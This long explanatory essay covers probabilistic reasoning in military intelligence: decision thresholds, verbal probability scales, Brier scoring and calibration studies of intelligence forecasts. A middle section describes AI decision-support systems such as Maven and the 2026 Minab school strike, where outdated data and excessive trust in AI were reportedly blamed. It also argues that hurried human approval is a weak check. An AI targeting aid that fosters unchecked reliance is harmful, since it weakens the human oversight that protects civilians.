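Information is most valuable when the probability is at the decision threshold, where the options are most evenly matched, rather than at 50 per cent, where uncertainty about the submarine is greatest.

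Real observations are worth less than perfect ones. Suppose a sonar buoy gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whether or not a submarine is there. A positive report raises the probability that it is there from 60 to 93 per cent, so the aircraft should go. A negative report lowers the probability to 14 per cent. The buoy reduces the expected cost from 6 to 2.6, so it is worth 3.4 units.

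A buoy that is right only 70 per cent of the time is worth nothing for this decision, because even a positive report raises the probability only to 78 per cent and the headquarters would still wait. But two such buoys with independent errors are worth about 1.1 units together, because two positive reports raise the probability to 89 per cent. A staff that judged each buoy separately would reject both, much as the watch officer in the earlier example discarded three weak reports.

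### Probabilities turned into words

The threshold is useful only if the decision-maker understands the estimate as it was meant. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells a case from 1961, when President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the chance of success was about 30 per cent, but their written report said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought readers would understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

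At a 30 per cent chance of success, a plan is worth trying only if the loss from failure would be less than 43 per cent of the gain from success. At 60 per cent, the loss could be almost one and a half times the gain and the plan would still be worth trying. However, the account relies on what Gray recalled years later, and nobody can know whether the figure would have changed Kennedy's mind.

US intelligence agencies have since tried to standardize what such words mean. The table shows two official scales. The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the agencies, divided the range into seven equal parts. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, adopted a scale with unequal parts in 2015.

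| Term | National Intelligence Council | Director of National Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | 0–14% | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 15–28% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 29–42% | 20–45% |
| Even chance | 43–56% | 45–55% |
| Likely | 57–71% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 72–85% | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 86–100% | 95–99% |

A probability of 90 per cent is "almost certain" on the first scale and "very likely" on the second. On both scales, "very likely" covers probabilities on either side of 83 per cent, so a headquarters that received only those words could not tell whether to send its aircraft.

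Readers without a scale in front of them disagree much more. In 1951 American analysts wrote in an intelligence estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. The Army captains Samet tested showed a similar spread for a single source rating. Official scales may narrow such differences, but only among readers who know them and remember to use them.

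### Probability and confidence

Intelligence reports also use the terms low, moderate and high confidence, which in principle describe how sound the basis for an estimate is. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent probability of landing heads. An analyst who has one doubtful report of a submarine in a bay might also put the probability that it is there at 50 per cent, but with low confidence. A commander can use both the probability and the confidence, because an estimate with a weak basis is more likely to change after a few more reports, which may be a reason to wait for them.

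Analysts often confuse how likely a claim is with how good the evidence for it is, as Friedman and colleagues show. The 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's presidential election included a scale of probability words, but its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about how likely this was or about how good the evidence was.

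### How much accuracy rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when rounded into a few categories. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers replaced each percentage forecast with the midpoint of its category. With three categories, for example, every forecast above 67 per cent became 83.3 per cent.

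They scored the forecasts by squared error, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. The table shows how much the error grew after rounding, with the mean first and the median in brackets. The last column represents phrases such as "we assess", from which a reader learns only that the writer thinks something is more likely than not.

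| Forecasters | Seven words, 2015 scale | Seven equal parts | Three confidence levels | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Best 2% ("superforecasters") | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

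The best forecasters lost the most accuracy when their forecasts were rounded. Their percentage losses look large partly because their errors were already so small. If a forecaster gives an event a 2 per cent chance and it does not happen, the error score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7 per cent, the midpoint of the lowest of the seven equal parts, raises the score to 0.0049, which is about twelve times as high but still very small. Even small differences can matter in warning of an attack, where the choice may be between a 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance.

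The study is strong evidence against reporting only a confidence level or "we assess". It is much weaker evidence against the 2015 scale, because rounding to that scale reduced most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1 per cent. But the researchers assumed that readers know the scale and take the midpoint of each range. They did not measure how much is lost when a reader misunderstands the words, as Kennedy did with "a fair chance", and that loss may well be larger. The forecasts were also for events about 11 weeks ahead on average, so they don't show how finely an analyst can judge what is in a valley now, or what will happen in five years.

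Critics object that numerical estimates suggest more precision than the analyst has. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". In 2007, the National Intelligence Council said it avoided figures because they would imply "more rigor than we intend".

The objection is partly valid for distinctions of a single percentage point. For the forecasters as a group, using more than about six categories on a typical question didn't measurably improve accuracy, though the limit for the average superforecaster was 11. But the difference between 60 and 70 per cent matters if the threshold for acting is 65. Vague words don't tell the reader how imprecise the estimate is either. An analyst can avoid both problems by giving a word, a figure or range, and a sentence on the evidence, such as "likely, 55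 to 70 per cent, based on one intercept and no imagery". Friedman and colleagues also recommend using figures alongside words, not in place of them.

An hour of training in probability helped people make finer distinctions in their forecasts, as did working in a team. Education and skill with numbers made little difference after the researchers adjusted for each person's general accuracy, so a dislike of mathematics is a weaker reason for analysts to avoid precise forecasts than they might think.

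### AI decision support in service

By 2026, many of the reports and estimates that reach a US headquarters pass through AI decision-support systems, which gather data from many sources, analyse them and display the results. The best known is the Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir. *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes Maven as deployed broadly across US commands, and NATO has its own version.

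CSET found advantages in four uses, including translating between allies' languages and building a common operational picture more quickly and reliably. Its first recommendation, however, is to "build and calibrate confidence" in such systems. People need to learn when to trust a system's output and when to doubt it.

Seck (2026) reports in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the US Air Force's special operations command, told a Senate committee that AI tools had sped up threat warnings in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. He said warnings used to take 20 to 30 minutes to reach a cockpit because people first had to convert top-secret intelligence to a lower classification. With AI tools, this took two or three seconds. A missile launcher driving at 40 km/h can travel 20 km in half an hour but only about 30 metres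 in three seconds, so a faster warning gives its position far more accurately. Conley said the service had data indicating that the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft", but he gave no number, and his assessment is not independent because the project belongs to his own command.

Speed suits this task because a false warning does little harm. If losing an aircraft is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary detour, a crew should turn away when the probability of a threat is above about 1 per cent, and it has little reason to wait for a second opinion. Where acting on a false warning would do grave and irreversible harm, the threshold is much higher and a further check is more valuable, so skipping it to save time may not be worthwhile.

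Public accounts of these systems describe their speed in more detail than how they show uncertainty. Any classifier score they display needs the corrections for base rate and changed conditions described earlier before anyone compares it with a threshold. The events at Minab made one relevant feature public.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

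The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation in late November, so the public record consists mainly of satellite images and statements by unnamed officials. One official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault (The Public's Radio, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*). President Trump disputes this. He said he had not read the Pentagon's report and "I don't think it was us", according to an Associated Press story in the Iron Mountain Daily News (2026). The number of munitions that hit the school was also still unknown, according to the same story.

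The strongest evidence concerns the data. The school stood beside or within a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and US forces believed the site was a naval base, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the complex had gained separate entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, so anyone with an internet connection could have seen that part of the site had changed nine years before the strike.

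The New York Times (2026) reported in March that US officers are expected to verify old Defense Intelligence Agency data with newer imagery or data from the agency responsible for satellite mapping. Three people told CNN that the platform contained alerts to recheck outdated intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for "expediency" (summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). A Wall Street Journal article, translated in InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026), describes an analyst's note about the data that nobody had acted on. If these accounts are right, the system warned users that the data might be outdated, but the warnings did not stop the decision.

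The role of AI is less certain. The New York Times reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. It added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. In September, Bloomberg reported that the internal review blamed old intelligence, late updates to satellite images and too much trust in AI, according to Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026).

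"Excessive trust" could mean that a program made a new mistake in identifying the site, or that people relied on a program to catch an old mistake and it did not. The published details fit the second reading better, though only the Pentagon's findings could settle the matter. The compound's description was out of date long before Maven used it, and an official in KEYT's report attributed the delay in publishing to failures that went back years.

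A building's use can change, so its record needs something like the prediction step that a tracking filter applies to a moving ship. Suppose 3 per cent of the buildings in a database change use each year. A description that was certainly right when an analyst entered it is 97 per cent likely to be right after one year and 74 per cent likely after ten. If a screen shows one-year-old and ten-year-old records in the same way, its users cannot see this difference. Showing the date of the last check would help, and lowering the stated probability as the record ages would help more.

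The number of decisions also matters. O'Connor reports that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. If each of 13,000 identifications were 99 per cent likely to be right, about 130 would still be wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions. Taking them is a legal duty that does not depend on a commander's estimate of costs.

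### Whether human approval is a check

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing in Washington on military AI with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. Witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

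Steven Feldstein of Carnegie, one of the listed witnesses, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each recommendation. He also said that because software combines so much of the intelligence, a flaw in its design can have outsized effects.

We can treat a reviewer's approval as one more report, with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose an identification is 90 per cent likely to be right. A hurried reviewer who sees only the program's conclusion might approve 99 per cent of correct identifications and 95 per cent of wrong ones. That approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.04 and raises the probability to 90.4 per cent. A reviewer with a recent image and time to study it might still approve 99 per cent of correct identifications but only 10 per cent of wrong ones, and that approval would raise the probability to 98.9 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows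 why requiring a person to approve every decision guarantees little unless the reviewer has separate evidence and can refuse.

Some members of Congress want firmer rules. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) describe steps toward such rules but find that important gaps in civilian protection remain.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, thinks people arguing over whether a person or a machine decides are overlooking the largest risk. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can make the same errors faster. Lewis wants militaries to ask for tools that help prevent civilian harm, which he says they rarely do, and to assess the results of operations that use AI. Without those assessments, he argues, they cannot tell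 whether the tools are making things better or worse.

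## Testing whether the probabilities can be trusted

Lewis urges assessing results, but this is harder for a probability than for a yes-or-no answer. If an analyst gives a 70 per cent chance that a ship will sail and it stays in port, the estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the less likely outcome occurred. A test therefore needs many forecasts, all written down before anyone knows the outcomes.

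### Scoring five forecasts by hand

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. In this invented example, a staff forecasts whether each of five ships will leave port by morning.

| Ship | Forecast | Did it sail? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
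| 1 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 2 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 3 | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 5 | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 0.80, so the Brier score, their average over the five ships, is 0.16. Two of the five ships sailed, so a forecaster who knew only that base rate and gave 40 per cent every time would have scored 0.24.

The score combines two qualities. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated events happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. They are related as follows:

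**Brier score = base-rate score − discrimination + calibration error**

Two of the three ships given 80 per cent sailed, or 67 per cent, and neither of the ships given 20 per cent did.

Calibration error = (3 × (0.80 − 0.67)² + 2 × (0.20 − 0)²) ÷ 5 = 0.027

Discrimination = (3 × (0.67 − 0.40)² + 2 × (0 − 0.40)²) ÷ 5 = 0.107

The Brier score is the uncertainty minus the discrimination plus the calibration error, or 0.24 − 0.107 + 0.027 = 0.16. A forecaster who always gives the base rate of 40 per cent is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate between ships, so the forecasts don't help a commander choose which ship to watch.

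The area under the ROC curve, another measure of discrimination, is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not, with ties counting as half. It is 0.83 here, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Forecasters also get their lowest, and therefore best, expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event is 70 per cent likely has an expected score of 0.21 for reporting 70 per cent, 0.25 for reporting 50 per cent and 0.30 for reporting 100 per cent.

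### Checking a tracker

A Kalman filter outputs a variance with each position estimate, and engineers can check whether its errors match that variance. They put a satellite navigation receiver on a cooperating ship to record its true position, then divide each squared error in the track by the filter's variance. For a position along a channel, the results should average about 1. For a position on a map, which has two coordinates, the equivalent average is about 2.

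Suppose the filter reports a variance of 0.8, as in the earlier channel example, and five test runs give errors of 0.5, 1.2, 2.0, 0.3 and 1.6 km. The average squared error is 1.67, or 2.1 times the reported variance. The filter looks overconfident, but five errors are too few to be sure, because a correct filter would give a ratio above 2.2 in one such test out of twenty. With 100 errors from separate runs, the corresponding limit is 1.24, so a ratio of 2.1 would be clear evidence of a fault.

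An overconfident filter also loses track of ships because it rejects too many correct reports. If the gaps between predictions and reports have twice the variance that the filter assumes, a gate designed to exclude 3 correct reports in 1,000 will exclude about 34.

In service, nobody knows the true positions, but engineers can still check whether the gaps between predictions and reports are as large as the filter's probabilities imply. This check misses an important fault, a constant error in the reports. If a radar places every ship 2 km too far east, the predictions shift east as well, and the gaps look normal.

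Missed and false tracks need a separate score. A program first pairs tracks with real ships that are within some maximum distance of them. It then adds up the pairs' position errors, plus a penalty for each ship without a track and each track without a ship. The next table compares two invented trackers watching three ships.

| | Tracker A | Tracker B |
|---|---|---|
| Position errors of ships found | 1 and 2 km | 1, 2 and 2 km |
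| Ships missed | 1 | 0 |
| False tracks | 1 | 4 |
| Score with 5 points per miss and 5 per false track | 13 | 25 |
| Score with 20 points per miss and 2 per false track | 25 | 13 |

The ranking reverses when the penalties change, so the penalties should reflect how much each mistake would harm the user. This kind of score also does not measure whether each track keeps the right identity. If two tracks swap labels when their ships cross, the score stays the same, even though the commander now mistakes the warship for the merchant ship and vice versa.

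### A test on a war that did not happen

Engineers can repeat a radar test as often as they like, but there are few chances to test a method of strategic warning. Zlotnick proposed replaying past crises, which include real surprises, but the testers know how each one ended. Live tests avoid hindsight, but most only show how a method performs when nothing surprising happens, because next week usually resembles this week. Zlotnick concluded that it would take many live tests to collect a few surprises, and that a few would still not settle which method was better on average.

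The CIA ran a live test in 1969, after clashes between the Soviet Union and China. In August, several intelligence officers warned that a major Soviet attack was probable within a month. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that on 30 August six senior analysts from six CIA offices separately put the probability at 20, 20, 25, 35, 40 and 85 per cent.

Each week in September, the analysts gave a new estimate in the ordinary way. They also went through a second procedure:

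1. Each analyst listed the events of the past week that had influenced his opinion, including things that had not happened, such as a call-up of Soviet reserves.
2. From these lists came a master list, which merged duplicates so that the events were roughly independent.
3. Each analyst estimated how likely it was that each event had really occurred, because they sometimes disagreed about the facts.
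4. Each analyst estimated how probable each event would be if an attack was coming and if it was not.
5. A version of Bayes' rule combined these figures with that analyst's calculated probability from the week before.

For example, one analyst, D, started with a 25 per cent probability of an attack. He might think that a week without a call-up had a probability of 0.5 before an attack and 0.95 otherwise (invented figures). If he was sure that a week had passed without a call-up, his probability of an attack would then fall to 15 per cent.

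No attack came. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability had always been lower than the intuitive one, so Fisk counted the Bayesian method as better for those five. The sixth analyst had started at 85 per cent, and his calculated probability was always higher than his intuitive one.

This is very weak evidence for the method. The six analysts were all forecasting the same event, so the trial had one outcome, not six. A rule that halved every analyst's estimate would have beaten intuition in all six cases. One quiet month also does little to distinguish a forecast of 20 per cent from one of 40 per cent. Its probability is 0.8 under the first forecast and 0.6 under the second, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

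Fisk also describes the hypothesis variously as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities, a major attack, a nuclear attack and a war. If a large conventional battle had broken out on the border, people could have disagreed about who had been right.

Fisk valued the method for recording how each analyst weighed the evidence, and did not claim that it produced better forecasts. Before the trial, analysts accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. Afterwards, the records showed that one analyst had treated Premier Kosygin's September visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another had taken it as a strong sign that there would be no war. The trial gives good support to the claim that the method makes such differences visible, since this benefit does not depend on whether a war broke out.

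### More quiet months

The CIA's Office of Political Research used a similar procedure for regular reports between 1974 and 1976. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* concentrates on the Middle East. Analysts submitted items of evidence, a coordinator circulated the combined list, and each analyst judged how probable each item would be under each of four hypotheses, such as a Syrian attack on Israel within 30 days.

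Most items of evidence changed the estimated probability only a little. In one of Schweitzer's examples, an Israeli minister says that the economy is one of "war and scarcity". An analyst gives that remark a probability of 0.99 if Israel is planning an attack and 0.8 if it is not, which raises the probability of an attack from 10 to 12 per cent.

None of the hostilities in the hypotheses occurred. Schweitzer reports that the calculations moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuition did, but acknowledges that the method's predictive value was hard to judge without a war. If each month is counted as a separate test, about 20 quiet months would be only 2.3 times as probable under a forecast that gave war a 1 per cent chance each month as under one that gave it 5 per cent. A single month with a war would have been five times as probable under the 5 per cent forecast.

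In the trials, some analysts adjusted their inputs to get the result they wanted when the charts identified participants by name. The organisers therefore made the calculated charts anonymous and added a separate chart where analysts could publish their hunches under their own names.

Evidence also became less reliable with age. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders promised that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, and Zlotnick points out that such a promise becomes weaker evidence over time because governments change their minds. Schweitzer's office therefore discarded older items and recalculated from the analysts' original probabilities, which they also updated from time to time. This keeps old evidence from accumulating, but an item loses all its weight on the day it is discarded.

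### Officers against their own numbers

Carr's test used a hypothetical scenario instead of a real war. She asked 13 British Army officers, all majors or above, to imagine advancing on an enemy outpost that had a 50 per cent chance of having been reinforced. Each officer supplied conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a reconnaissance team would report armour if it was there. Carr put these into a Bayesian network and compared its results with the officer's direct judgements.

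After one report, the officers' direct estimates were fairly close, on average, to those from their networks. As reports of anti-tank weapons and mortars were added to a report of armour, the direct estimates rose further than the networks' estimates. A second group of ten officers showed the same pattern. Nine of them thought that even an ordinary outpost would have anti-tank weapons, so a report of such weapons should hardly have changed their minds.

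Carr also worked with a military historian on the signs that preceded the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973. The table shows his probability that Arab intentions were hostile, given clear intelligence.

| Signs observed | Direct judgement | His own network |
|---|---|---|
| Large build-up of air defences | 50% | 37% |
| The same, plus partial mobilisation | 60% | 52% |
| The same, plus concentration of forces | 80% | 57% |
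| The same, plus departure of foreign citizens | 90% | 67% |

Since war did break out, Fisk's criterion would favour the historian's intuition. The historian already knew the outcome, so this doesn't show that intuition is better, but it does show how easily a single case can favour either method.

Carr thinks the gaps arose mainly because people find it hard to handle reports that depend on one another, but says the officers may also have pictured the situation differently from the network. An officer might reasonably think that armour, anti-tank weapons and mortars together imply a much larger force than any of them alone, and a network with no variable for the size of the force would not capture this. The experiment measured consistency, not accuracy, because the fictional outpost had no true state to check against.

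Carr's results also seem to conflict with Schweitzer's. He found that calculation moved probabilities away from 50 per cent faster than intuition did, and she found the reverse. Their models may explain the difference. Schweitzer's procedure multiplied in every item that an analyst chose to rate and relied on the analyst to leave out overlapping ones. Carr's networks included poor visibility and jamming, which make each report weaker evidence. If so, neither result is strong evidence about people in general, and "Bayesian" is too broad a label for what the trials compared.

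### The Canadian record

A much larger study, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), scored 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports. Fifteen analysts in a Canadian government unit had made the forecasts about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of the reports, they gave each forecast a probability out of ten. Experts from outside the unit later judged whether the events had happened.

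| Measure | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.074 | 0.240 for always giving the base rate |
| Discrimination | 0.182 | 0.240 would be perfect |
| Calibration error | 0.016 | 0 would be perfect |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.940 | 0.5 for guesswork |

In 94 per cent of cases, the forecast was on the correct side of 50 per cent. The stated probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points. Most of this calibration error came from underconfidence. Events that the analysts called likely happened more often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The analysts were most cautious on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

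Mandel and Barnes corrected most of this afterwards by raising the odds to the power of 2.2. A forecast of 75 per cent has odds of 3 to 1, which become about 11 to 1, or 92 per cent. The typical gap fell to about 4 percentage points. But they chose the power that best fitted these same forecasts, and they warn other organisations not to copy it without studying their own records. Their simplified version, which used only the unit's existing scale, also turned 90 per cent into 100, which no later report could revise.

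The study left out some forecasts, including the roughly one-fifth of numerical forecasts whose outcomes were unclear. Giving the unclear outcomes partial marks raised the Brier score only to 0.090. Counting vaguely worded forecasts as 50 per cent gave a score of 0.097, so these exclusions do not explain the good results.

### Were the questions easy?

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, objected that forecasters may score well because the questions are easy. Forecasting the weather is easier in Phoenix, where it seldom varies, than in St. Louis. They noted that over half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which requires being right with at least 90 per cent confidence. (The remaining forecasts must then have averaged about 0.14 or worse.) Experts had rated the questions' difficulty only after the events, when an outcome can look more predictable than it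 was. Nearly all the forecasts were also for less than a year ahead.

Mandel and Barnes replied with a larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017). It examined 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which used words clear enough to translate into probabilities. These again showed very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. Forecasts presented as key judgements were as accurate as the rest. Near-certain forecasts (at or below 5 per cent, or at or above 95 per cent) discriminated less well than the others, whereas they should have discriminated best if easy questions explained the results.

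The reply only partly answers the objection, because an analyst's certainty is an imperfect guide to how easy a question is, and key judgements can be easy too. A better test would compare the analysts with a simple rule, such as "nothing will change", on the same events. The study compared them only with several guesswork strategies, which is a low standard for experts on the region. The analysts did much better than these strategies, even when all 1,609 untranslatable forecasts were counted as 50 per cent.

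Nobody can say whether those 1,609 forecasts, 44 per cent of the total, were right. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, add that even forecasts with translatable words lose considerable accuracy when readers interpret the words in their own way.

Other national security officials have done far worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When these officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 58 per cent of the time. In the earlier example of the submarine in the bay, the patrol aircraft should be sent only if the probability is above 83 per cent, so a commander who took that 90 per cent literally would send it when it should stay.

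The officials were answering a survey, whereas the Canadian analysts knew they might have to defend their forecasts, which managers and colleagues had reviewed. Friedman therefore treats his results as evidence about intuition rather than finished intelligence. The results matter for a watch officer who has to give a probability in seconds with no review. The officials' overconfidence also fell significantly after two minutes of training, so such training is easy to recommend.

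### Competitions and simple baselines

When forecasters answer the same questions, easy questions distort comparisons of their accuracy much less. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared US intelligence reports with a prediction market, where analysts trade on what will happen and the price serves as a probability. The market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the truth. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a reply to the study, disputes the conclusion that the market is more accurate. It points out that analysts who write traditional reports are under far greater pressure to account for their judgements, so even a real advantage for the market would be hard to explain.

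Commanders often need to forecast the scale of an event as well as whether it will happen. Contests such as the VIEWS Prediction Challenge, in which researchers forecast deaths in armed conflict, therefore require a full probability distribution and compare the entries with simple benchmarks.

Suppose a forecaster gives a district a 70 per cent chance of no attacks next month, a 20 per cent chance of one to nine, and a 10 per cent chance of ten or more. The forecast probability is then 0.7 for "none" and 0.9 for "nine or fewer". To score the forecast, we compare each probability with 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then add the squared errors. A month with no attacks gives 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10, and a month with ten or more gives 0.7² + 0.9² = 1.30. A baseline forecast that always gives "no attacks" a 100 per cent chance would score 0 in the first case and 2 in the second.

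If 95 months in 100 are quiet and the other five are violent, the forecaster averages 0.16 and the baseline 0.10, so the baseline gets the better score even though it never predicts violence. A better baseline, which gives a 5 per cent chance of serious violence every month, scores 0.095. To beat it, a forecaster has to raise the probability before the violent months and lower it before the quiet ones.

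### What the scores miss

Average scores give little weight to rare disasters. Tetlock and Mellers remark that analysts who were wrong only once, but missed a world war, should not expect praise. The Brier score penalizes a missed attack and a false alarm equally if the probability errors are the same size. Evaluators can correct for this by also calculating the losses that decisions based on the forecasts would have caused.

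Near misses are harder to score. If two navies narrowly avoid a fatal clash, a forecaster who gave the clash a 30 per cent chance scores worse than one who gave it 1 per cent, even though the first may have understood the situation better.

Many military outcomes also stay secret, and those that become known may be a biased sample. A crew that boards only ships it considers suspicious learns how often its suspicions are wrong, but not how many smugglers it lets pass. Inspecting a few of the other ships at random would let it estimate that number. An opponent can also conceal outcomes, or change its behaviour once it learns which signs the other side relies on. After such a change, earlier calibration results are a poor guide to whether the probabilities can still be trusted.

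Forecasts can also change the events they describe. Suppose a headquarters issues ten warnings, each correctly giving an 80 per cent chance of attack, and sends reinforcements every time. If the reinforcements deter half of the eight attacks that would have come, only four happen, and the warnings look overconfident. Analysts can avoid this by forecasting what will happen if the headquarters sends no reinforcements, but once it sends them, nobody can score that forecast. The 2014 Canadian study excluded conditional forecasts, which made up 15 per cent of the judgements in the reports.

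Testers who check a program one stage at a time can also miss the uncertainty lost between stages, as in the earlier example of three stages that each passed on only a best guess. Every stage can pass its own test while the final probability is too high, so testers need to compare the final probability with what is actually on the ground.

Locher and Costa report in *Ontological Considerations for Uncertainty Propagation in High Level Information Fusion* that fusion specialists had no agreed way to compare methods of handling uncertainty at these higher levels, though a working group had begun to develop one. Any such comparison also has to allow for outcomes missing from a program's list of possibilities. Schweitzer quotes the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke's warning that an enemy always seems to have three courses open to him and usually takes the fourth. Increased activity at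 military bases, for example, might mean an exercise, a crackdown on unrest, a coup or preparations for war, and a program limited to those four will divide all its probability among them even when the real explanation is a fifth.
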